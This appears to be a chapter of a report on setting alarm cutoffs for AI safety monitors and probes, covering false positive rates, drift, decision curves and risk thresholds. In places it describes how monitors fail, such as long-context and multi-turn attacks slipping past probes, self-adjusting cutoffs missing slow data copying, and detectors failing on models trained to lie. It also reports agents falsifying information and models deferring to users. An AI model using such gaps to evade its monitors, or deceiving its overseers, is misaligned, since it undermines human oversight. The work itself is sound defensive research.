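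Anthropic also treats users differently, offering vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser guards. Suppose a type of request is ten times as common among attackers' requests as among legitimate users' requests. If one in 1,000 of all requests is harmful, a request of this type has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If vetting reduces the overall rate to one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.01%. With a cutoff of 0.2%, the system should block the request from a member of the public and answer it for a vetted biologist.

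## Alarms from anomaly detectors and probes

Developers usually train guard classifiers on examples of harmful requests, which don't exist for kinds of misuse nobody has seen yet. An *anomaly detector* needs only examples of normal activity. It raises an alarm when new activity looks different from those examples, for instance when an AI agent that normally edits spreadsheets starts scanning a network.

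### Cutoffs from percentiles

To set the cutoff, developers score a reference sample of normal activity and choose a percentile of the scores. With 1,000 normal sessions and a target false positive rate of 1%, the cutoff is about the tenth-highest score. They then keep this cutoff fixed and compare every new session's score with it.

Developers can also set a cutoff for a probe, like the one that screens requests to Claude Fable 5.1. Probes need almost no extra compute because they read *activations*, the numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Probes learn from both harmful and harmless examples, so developers can use either group's scores to set the cutoff. A cutoff at the 99th percentile of the harmless scores gives a false positive rate of about 1%, while one at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores gives a detection rate of about 95%. Either choice fixes only one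 of these rates and does not determine the other.

A percentile from a small sample is only an estimate. With 1,000 reference cases, the true false positive rate of a "1%" cutoff can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many cases are needed to limit the false positive rate with 95% confidence. Suppose a developer sets the cutoff at the highest of n harmless scores. The chance that more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it is at most 0.95^n, which drops below 5% when n reaches 59. A 1% limit requires 299 cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 cases, so the method set no cutoff and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

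### Two customary operating points

An *operating point* is the pair of error rates at a particular cutoff. Research on anomaly detection often reports the false positive rate at 95% detection, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, while work on probes often reports the detection rate at 1% false positives. Neither operating point is chosen by weighing the harm of missed detections against the harm of false alarms. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter, calls its 1% limit "a deployment choice, not a theoretical constant". Above roughly that level, users report alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass the detector.

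Researchers disagree on what FPR95 means. Its common definition is the share of normal cases that a detector flags when the cutoff catches 95% of anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses it for the share of anomalies that a detector misses when the cutoff flags 5% of normal cases. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomaly scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. This detector's FPR95 is 61% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

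The choice of cutoff may matter little when comparing detectors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that in 83% of 48 comparisons, the method with the best results across all cutoffs was also in the leading group at 95% detection. But whether a detector is good enough to use also depends on how rare harmful cases are.

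### One harmful case in 100,000

Suppose one case in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful cases with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million cases:

| | Cases | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 1% | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 9.5, a false positive rate of 9.5 / 999,990, or about 0.00095%. By Gao's calculation, a developer would need about 315,000 independent harmless cases to guarantee a rate that low. The detector would also have to keep catching 95% of harmful cases at the much stricter cutoff.

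In practice, the number of human reviewers may determine the cutoff. If five reviewers can each check 40 alarms a day and the system handles a million cases a day, the cutoff has to be around the 200th-highest daily score, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.02%. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the rate has to halve, even though the cases are no less dangerous than before.

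Suppose the detector catches 40% of harmful cases at this cutoff, so the team finds four a day. With ten more reviewers, the company could lower the cutoff, check 600 alarms and catch 60%. The 400 extra reviews would find two more harmful cases, so hiring the reviewers makes sense if catching one more case is worth 200 reviews. Applying a customary 1% limit leaves out this comparison.

### The same cutoff on different requests

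Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether a probe's cutoff still works on requests from another source. He built six probes, using two designs on each of three models, and set each probe's cutoff at the fifth percentile of its scores on 595 harmful reference requests. Every probe caught 95% of those requests and blocked 1 of 479 harmless ones (0.2%).

Schwarz then applied the frozen cutoffs to pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. For example, a request to adapt malware for an attack shares much of its vocabulary with a request to analyse malware after one. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones, at least 60 times the rate on the reference data. On three other sets, they caught 56% to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of harmless ones.

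Simpler probes did much worse. Schwarz trained them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from public datasets and again set the cutoff for 95% detection. The last column of the table shows their results on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Matched harmless requests blocked (of 70) | XSTest prompts blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
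| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

A developer who checked false positives only on XSTest would have thought these cutoffs were excellent. Fifteen alternative probes, with cutoffs set by the same rule, had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

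Moving the cutoff helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new cutoffs for the simpler probes using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the two error rates still averaged 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also varied between pairs, so a harmless question on one topic could outscore a harmful question on another, and no single cutoff could separate all the harmful questions from the harmless ones.

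Language models wrote the pairs, and no second person checked Schwarz's labels. The pairs were also meant to be hard, so the results don't predict how often a probe would block ordinary users. They are more relevant to people such as security analysts, whose legitimate work often concerns dangerous topics.

### Probes for deception and other behaviour

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at AISI in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. With the code corrected, detection fell to 73.2%.

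Other probes have ranked cases very well but caught few of them at strict cutoffs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for agents that falsify information. Gao tested one for high-stakes requests and another that predicts whether an agent will obey instructions an attacker has hidden in its data.

| Probe | Area under the ROC curve | False positive limit | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification (*AgentDecept*) | 0.979 | 2% | 57% |
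| Falsification (*AgentDecept*) | 0.979 | 1% | 19% |
| High-stakes requests (Gao) | 0.945 | 5% | 50% |
| Obeying hidden instructions (Gao) | 0.922 | 5% | 0 of 38 cases |

The area under the curve depends on every harmless case, while a strict cutoff depends on the few that score highest. If those few outscore most of the harmful cases, the probe will catch very few of the harmful cases at a 1% limit on false alarms, however well it ranks the other harmless cases.

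A small sample of harmless reference cases can force a cutoff higher than necessary. Gao had only 69 such cases for the high-stakes probe, so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% meant setting the cutoff at the highest harmless score. The actual rate was about 1%, and a larger sample would have allowed a lower cutoff that caught more high-stakes cases. For hidden instructions, cutoffs meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20% on the test data, probably because the test cases differed from the reference cases.

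Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing scores 50%. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities scored 81% to 85% when models lied because a prompt told them to, but only 50% to 65% on the models trained to lie. A language model that read these models' written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Results at a cutoff chosen on prompted lies are therefore weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

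### Monitors for Gemini and Claude

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose cutoffs by minimising a weighted error in which the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate.

If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, these weights treat a missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even though they seem to put users' convenience first. Per million prompts, each percentage point of false positives means about 10,000 needless flags, while ten percentage points of misses mean one missed attack.

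The researchers set the cutoffs on short prompts and then tested the probes on very long ones, most of them filled with computer code.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

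Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, some will probably score high by chance. The researchers selected the third design for further tests, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

Even the probe's 0.7% false positive rate would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. The researchers therefore tried two cutoffs. They used the probe's classification for prompts that scored below the lower cutoff or above the upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

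Anthropic tested a similar arrangement on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without acting on its verdicts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier and that the system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. If only one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at least 490 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes.

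Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoffs of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.07% and 0.04%. The mismatch between reference and live data lowered the refusal rate, but the figures don't show whether the systems also missed more attacks.

### When the model changes under the probe

A probe reads a particular model's internal activations, so updating that model can shift the probe's scores even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set cutoffs at 1% false positives and then replaced the models with updated versions. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

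The largest rise in false positives, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions, but the area under the curve fell by only 0.006. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a cutoff that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would push about 15% of harmless prompts over the cutoff without changing how the prompts rank.

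Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. False positives fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, and detection fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might have thought the detector had improved.

Across 156 combinations of updates and model layers, checking the area under the curve after each update flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Shire and Kim instead rescored stored harmless prompts and estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the scores. This method flagged 92% of those cases and raised a false alarm in about 10% of the others.

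### Resetting the cutoff

The simplest repair is to score the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and take the same percentile again. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target without any new labels. But it doesn't restore detection. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

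The reference sample must also contain no harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm target, the cutoff depends on the ten or so highest scores. When the researchers replaced ten harmless prompts with the ten harmful ones that the probe scored highest, the cutoff rose so much that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the cutoff from unlabelled live traffic is riskier. If harmful requests become more common, they raise the score at the chosen percentile and therefore the cutoff. In Shire and Kim's test, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts after the harmful share of traffic was increased from 1% to 5%.

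Some monitors continuously adjust their cutoffs to keep the alarm rate on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that they can hold the rate steady even under adversarial changes in the data, but that they also adapt to slow changes of any kind and so can miss them. If an agent copies slightly more data each week, the cutoff can rise with the amount copied, and the alarm rate will stay normal. Adjusting the cutoff faster or slower affects which slow changes the monitor misses but can't eliminate the problem.

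### Testing again and again

Operators have to test for drift repeatedly to know when a cutoff needs resetting, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

A *sequential test* accumulates evidence over time. In a common version, CUSUM, the operator subtracts an allowance from each day's count, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose a monitor normally flags 10 of 1,000 reference cases a day, the allowance is 12, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 15. At the normal rate, the total keeps returning to zero. If the monitor starts flagging 15 cases a day, the total grows by about 3 a day and sets off the alarm in about five days.

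The alarm level is a cutoff. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a drift monitor for models that predict patients' risks of disease. Raising its cutoff from 4 to 8 standard deviations increased the average time between false alarms from 10 monitoring periods to 52. But the monitor then detected 38 of 48 artificial shifts instead of 41, and the average detection delay grew from about 1,800 patients to 3,400.

Alarm cutoffs developed on one model don't always transfer to others. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

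A drift cutoff also has to reflect how much data the monitor will use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a detector that compares an agent's latest 100 samples with 500 reference samples. Setting the cutoff by comparing two halves of the reference sample ignores the extra noise in a group of only 100. As a result, a cutoff meant to flag a normal agent 5% of the time flagged it about 90% of the time. Setting the cutoff by repeatedly drawing groups of 500 and 100 from the reference data fixes this.

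*Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Many of them work like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so a test that raises an alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents an anytime-valid test for changes in calibration. The test works best for lasting changes, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it worsens.

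False alarms also add up when a single task is checked many times. If ten independent checks each have a 5% false positive rate, a harmless task has about a 40% chance of setting off an alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the target rate for the whole task by the number of checks, so a 5% target becomes 0.5% per check. This works even if the errors are related. Gao instead takes the highest score from each harmless task and sets the cutoff from those scores.

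With a million separate cases, limiting the chance of even one false alarm to 5% would usually make the cutoff far too strict. If the cases are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false to a chosen level q. Each case gets a p-value, here roughly the share of harmless reference cases that score at least as high. The operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q / m, and flags the first k cases.

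To flag 18 cases out of a million with q at 50%, the 18th-smallest p-value must be at most 18 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, or 0.0009%. This is close to the false positive rate at which half the alarms were real in the earlier example. A reference sample of 1,000 can't produce a p-value below about 0.1%, so the procedure would usually raise no alarms with a sample of that size.

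## Reporting the whole curve instead of one point

The *AgentDecept* probe for falsified information had an area under the ROC curve of 0.979 but caught only 19% of cases at a 1% false positive limit. Either figure alone would mislead readers about the probe. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the results at every cutoff.

### How to read the curves

To draw an ROC curve, researchers start with a cutoff so high that the detector flags nothing, then lower it until the detector flags everything. Lowering the cutoff slightly catches many more harmful cases and adds few false alarms where the curve is steep, but mostly adds false alarms where it is flat.

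For rare dangers, the useful part of the curve is the far left, where false positives are few, but measuring it takes the most data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no detection rate at 1% false positives for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases, because a single false alarm would exceed that limit.

A precision-recall curve plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of harmful cases caught. Unlike an ROC curve, it changes with the base rate, so a curve drawn on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful is a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

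Capability tests also produce curves. When success is plotted against the token budget, the right-hand end matters most, because if the curve is still rising there, as on AISI's simulated company network, the highest score so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Plotting success against the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, while model Y has a 20% chance on every task. X leads when each model gets one attempt per task, but with three independent attempts Y solves about 49% of tasks on average and X still solves 40%.

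| Attempts allowed | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

A 30% cutoff on a single attempt would restrict only X, and a 50% cutoff on ten attempts would restrict only Y.

For harmful replies, the curve plots the harm rate against the cutoff. The drop between two cutoffs is the share of replies that score between them. In the sweep of 11 models described earlier, about a third of glm-5's scenarios scored between 0.1 and 0.3, so moving the cutoff within that range could easily change the verdict. The exact cutoff hardly matters where the curve is flat.

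### Two detectors whose curves cross

The table shows two invented detectors at the same false positive rates.

| Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases caught by A | Harmful cases caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 98% |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.83 for A and 0.90 for B. At a 1% false positive rate, however, A catches three times as many harmful cases as B. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 8%. B gets its larger area to the right of that crossing, which takes up more than nine tenths of the graph's width but covers false positive rates too high to be useful for an alarm on live traffic.

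Even curves with equal areas can differ greatly at low false positive rates. A machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), shows two such curves. With false positives under 10%, one reaches 80% detection and the other only 50%. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) illustrates a compromise, which is to measure only the area up to a 10% false positive rate, though someone still has to choose that limit. On that measure, A scores 0.062 and B scores 0.046, out of a possible 0.1.

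Real detectors show similar gaps. The strongest monitor in one of Gao's tests had an area under the curve of 0.957 but caught 64% of harmful cases with a 5% false positive limit and 74% with a 10% limit. In *Probing and Steering*, five deception probes had areas of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data and caught 2% to 8% of deceptive cases at 1% false positives, not much better than the 1% expected from guessing. The probe with the second-largest area caught 3.3%, less than the 5.5% caught by the probe with the third-largest.

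A single curve can still mislead if it pools different kinds of attack or comes from one lucky sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) repeatedly tested jailbreak detectors that rely on a bank of reference prompts, using a different random draw of those prompts each time. For one type of attack on a Mistral model, detection ranged from 0% to 100% between draws, although the overall area under the curve changed relatively little. Among 50 runs, the one with the preset random seed had the largest average area for three of the four models and the second-largest for the fourth. Publishing a separate curve for each type of attack, along with its spread across repeated runs, would reveal both problems.

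### Decision curves

An ROC curve doesn't include the harm done by each kind of error. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, adds it through a quantity called *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of harmful cases flagged, FP is the number of harmless cases flagged, n is the total number of cases, and t is the probability at which the decision-maker would act. When t is 10%, a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so nine needless biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

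*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses an example in which 10% of men with a raised blood marker have dangerous prostate cancer. One test catches 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, so per 100 men it finds four cancers and leads to nine needless biopsies. At a t of 10%, its net benefit is 4 − 9 × 1/9 = 3 per 100 men, as good as finding three cancers with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone finds all ten cancers but leads to 90 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is 10 − 90 × 1/9 = 0, the same as biopsying no one.

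The curve plots net benefit over a range of t and includes two simple alternatives, acting on everyone and acting on no one. A test is worth using only if it beats both. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think no reasonable doctor or patient would demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. Within that range, a statistical model does best except below about 2% or 3%, where biopsying everyone is better.

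### A decision curve for a safety alarm

Suppose detectors A and B each monitor a million sessions of an AI agent, 1,000 of them harmful. An alarm pauses the session until a person checks it. Each detector gives only a few different scores, all calibrated. A gives its top score to 600 harmful and 9,990 harmless sessions, so that score is 5.7%. A's next score is 0.11%, and B's top two scores are 2.0% and 0.66%. Each detector scores its remaining sessions below 0.05%.

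If the operator pauses sessions with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, only A's top group qualifies. A's net benefit per million sessions is then 600 − 9,990 × 0.01 / 0.99 = 499.

| Pause at a probability of | Harm of a miss, in needless pauses | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of pausing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 600 | 700 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 580 | 600 | −1,002 |
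| 0.5% | 199 | 550 | 298 | −4,020 |
| 1% | 99 | 499 | 99 | −9,091 |
| 3% | 32 | 291 | 0 | −29,897 |

B is better if a missed harmful session is more than about 450 times as bad as a needless pause. Otherwise A is better. Knowing this is much more useful to an operator than knowing the two areas, 0.83 and 0.90.

Net benefit also reveals bad calibration, which an ROC curve can't show. If A's scores were all ten times too high, an operator who paused sessions at 1% would also pause those whose true risk was 0.11%. That would catch 100 more harmful sessions but add 89,910 needless pauses. Net benefit would drop from 499 to −309, so the operator would do better without the detector. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate model whose risk estimates were too low and which did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk.

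The calculation can also include the burden of running a detector. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests one would run to find one real case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 10,000 sessions, the burden is 1/10,000 per session, or 100 per million. Subtracting 100 leaves A with 399 and B with −1 at a t of 1%, so running B would be slightly worse than having no alarm.

When a product already blocks nearly everything in some field, as Fable 5 did with biology at launch, counting the needless interventions avoided may be easier. At a t of 10%, the prostate model was as good as a policy that spared about 40 of every 100 men a needless biopsy without missing any cancers.

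### Can an average replace the choice?

People who don't know t could average the results over many values of t. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that some familiar measures already do this. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, gives equal weight to every t from 0% to 100%. With calibrated scores, the area under the ROC curve is also an average over t, but the detector's own scores determine the weights, so the implied harm of a missed attack would depend on which detector was being tested.

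Flores and colleagues sensibly recommend averaging only over a plausible range, but the choice of range can decide the result. Averaging evenly from 0.1% to 1% puts A's net benefit about 240 per million above B's, while averaging from 0.1% to 0.3% puts B's about 20 per million above A's.

They do see a use for the area under the curve when staff can act on only a fixed number of cases but don't yet know how many. This applies to a review team of uncertain size, but not to an automatic filter that judges each request separately.

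### Running a study in every defensible way

A verdict also depends on choices other than the cutoff, such as which judge to use or which cases to exclude. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the defensible options for each choice and repeat the study with every combination. For example, three judges, two sets of instructions and two scoring rules give 12 versions. A *specification curve* plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see how many versions support each verdict.

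*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used this method to study whether scaffolds make models less safe. It tested six models on four benchmarks and scored more than 60,000 answers. A scaffold that splits each question into parts and combines the answers lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Gringras repeated the analysis in 18 ways, leaving out particular models or benchmarks and changing how unreadable answers counted, and the drop was statistically significant every time.

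Results were much less consistent for a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. The main analysis found a small but significant 0.8-point drop in safety, but in a broader set of 384 analyses, 74.2% found a significant improvement. Either result would have looked conclusive if reported alone.

Even the calculation of uncertainty changed some verdicts. Gringras's first version of the smaller curve did not account for repeated use of the same questions. Correcting this changed 13 of 54 comparisons from non-significant to significant without changing any of the estimates.

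The 74.2% is not the probability that the scaffold helps, because all the analyses reuse the same answers and the percentage depends on which choices the researcher includes. If two of four scoring rules support a finding, the share is 50%. Adding two near copies of one of the supporting rules raises it to 67% without adding any evidence. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, but one curve varied only three of them and the other only nine.

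The judge model's instructions are an obvious thing to vary in such an analysis. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the prompt for a single judge model on six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Changing the prompt moved the measured harm rate by up to 24.2 points, and rewording alone moved it by up to 20.1. The ranking of the models changed less. On average, switching from one prompt to another changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. A buyer comparing models could therefore tolerate this variation better than a regulator with a fixed pass mark.

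The form of a question can also change whether a model passes. Gringras tested whether models would defer to a user's opinion, asking the same questions once as multiple choice and once with free answers. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 42% of the time in multiple choice and 75% with free answers, while GPT-5.2 went from 57% to 60%. With a pass mark of 50%, Opus would fail the multiple-choice version and pass the other, and GPT-5.2 would pass both. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't show that Opus behaves more safely when it can answer freely.

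Fogliato and colleagues drew a specification curve for their deception audit of GPT-5.5. Using a different model to play the user raised the compliance rate from 82% to above 90%. They point out that deciding which alternatives are reasonable is a substantive choice, and they prefer to keep the definition of deception fixed and vary only how they measure it. This is a good rule because a disagreement about what counts as deception could otherwise be mistaken for measurement error.

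### Several lines instead of one

Companies can apply the same idea to capability thresholds by setting several levels, each with its own response, as Google DeepMind does with its tracked levels. Having several levels is especially important in biology, because no company can ethically test whether its model could take someone all the way to a working weapon. The evidence is always partial, so when a threshold describes the finished weapon, one missing step is enough to argue that the model has not crossed it.

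Intermediate warning levels could instead use things companies can measure, such as the time a model saves or how often experts have to correct it. Suppose Anthropic had set warning levels at 10, 20 and 40 working days saved. Mythos 5.2, which saved an estimated 15 days, would have crossed the first level without anyone having to argue that it could replace a world-leading specialist. Crossing that level might require tighter access controls. Such levels would also shift the burden of proof onto the company.

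For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a series of stages, from helping with multi-step operations, to finding vulnerabilities independently, to breaking into well-protected targets without human help. They argue that AI systems have already reached the middle stage for open-source software, citing one that found 203 previously unknown flaws. Under a single cyber threshold, this ability would either not count or count the same as the ability to take over a bank.

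But the proposal from Anterola and colleagues also shows how hard it is to build a ladder. Only the lowest rung has a numerical trigger, at least one completion of The Last Ones, and elsewhere the paper uses the same test for the end-to-end rung. The abilities also don't develop in a fixed order. The paper cites an analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws but less clearly ahead in finding them. Anterola and colleagues therefore track the two abilities separately, which requires more tests and cutoffs.

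Each additional cutoff is another one to dispute. If a test's scores are uncertain by 4 points either way, a single cutoff at 50 leaves scores between 46 and 54 in doubt, which is 8% of a 100-point scale. Cutoffs at 20, 40, 60 and 80 leave 32% of the scale in doubt. Each mistake matters less, though, as long as the responses increase in small steps. If the first level brings nearly all the safeguards, the other levels add little protection but still cause disputes.

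A safety margin is a simpler version of the same idea. A developer whose danger line is 50 might start adding safeguards at 36, allowing 8 points for measurement error and 6 for improvements in prompts and tools before the next test. If the developer's full response starts at 36, the margin only lowers the cutoff. It becomes a separate level only if crossing it brings a lighter response, such as more frequent testing. The developer also has to justify the margin's size, which Anthropic couldn't do for its old sixfold buffer.

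### Someone still has to decide when to act

The main objection to all these methods is that a developer must eventually release a model or hold it back. Vickers and colleagues agree that nobody can use a risk estimate without deciding what level of risk justifies action, but they call using a decision curve to choose that level a fundamental misunderstanding. In the alarm example, A's net benefit is highest at 0.1%, but only because false alarms are assumed to do very little harm in that row. Choosing 0.1% for that reason would be circular. The decision-maker has to choose a reasonable range for t first and then compare the detectors within it.

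Curves can still show whether a disagreement about t needs resolving. Suppose one manager wants to pause sessions at a 0.5% chance of harm and another at 3%. With detector A, they would pause the same 10,590 sessions, because none score between 0.11% and 5.7%. With detector B, the first manager would pause 100,700 sessions and the second would pause none. The managers can agree to install A without settling their disagreement, but they would have to settle it if B were the only detector available.

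## Stating probabilities and expected harm

A decision curve needs calibrated probabilities, which tests of dangerous capabilities don't produce. Some researchers want developers to estimate how likely a model is to cause harm and how much harm it could cause. A developer could then report a probability instead of "crossed" or "not crossed", and compare it with a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be.

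### From a capability line to a risk line

Other dangerous industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

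Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. The harm a model does depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. Measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would also stop a company from accidentally being much stricter about one than another. But risk is far harder to estimate than capability, so they recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then mainly test models against those thresholds.

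In a hypothetical example, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. A developer sets a limit: its model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack by more than 10 in 100,000.

| What the model can do | Each group's chance of success | Added yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook questions | 1 in a million | None |
| Correct laboratory mistakes | 3 in a million | 4 in 100,000 |
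| Guide the whole project | 10 in a million | 18 in 100,000 |

The capability threshold belongs between the second and third rows. With 60 groups instead of 20, a model that corrects laboratory mistakes would add 12 in 100,000, so the threshold would have to be lower even though the model is the same.

Developers can rarely estimate probabilities and expected harm reliably, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds for now, but not determine them. A company could keep a threshold that seems too lax given the risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust that estimate.

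### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues, who proposed the shared cutoff for hacking ability, also estimated the harm that a capable model could add. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

One analysis divides cybercrime into ten types, counts the extra attacks that AI makes possible, and adds up the results. The table shows its figures for a model like Claude Mythos Preview if anyone could use it through a public API.

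| Type of attack | Extra attacks per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
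| Six other types | | | | $21.7 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

They then multiply by an *exposure* factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skill criminals to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate users.

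The benchmark is $1 billion a year, taken from the California and New York laws. To stay below it, the developer would have to cut exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of public access. But all the dollar figures scale with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Yearly cost of cybercrime | Added by public access | Added by vetted access | Exposure that keeps added harm to $1 billion |
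|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $0.06 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $0.63 billion | 0.74% |

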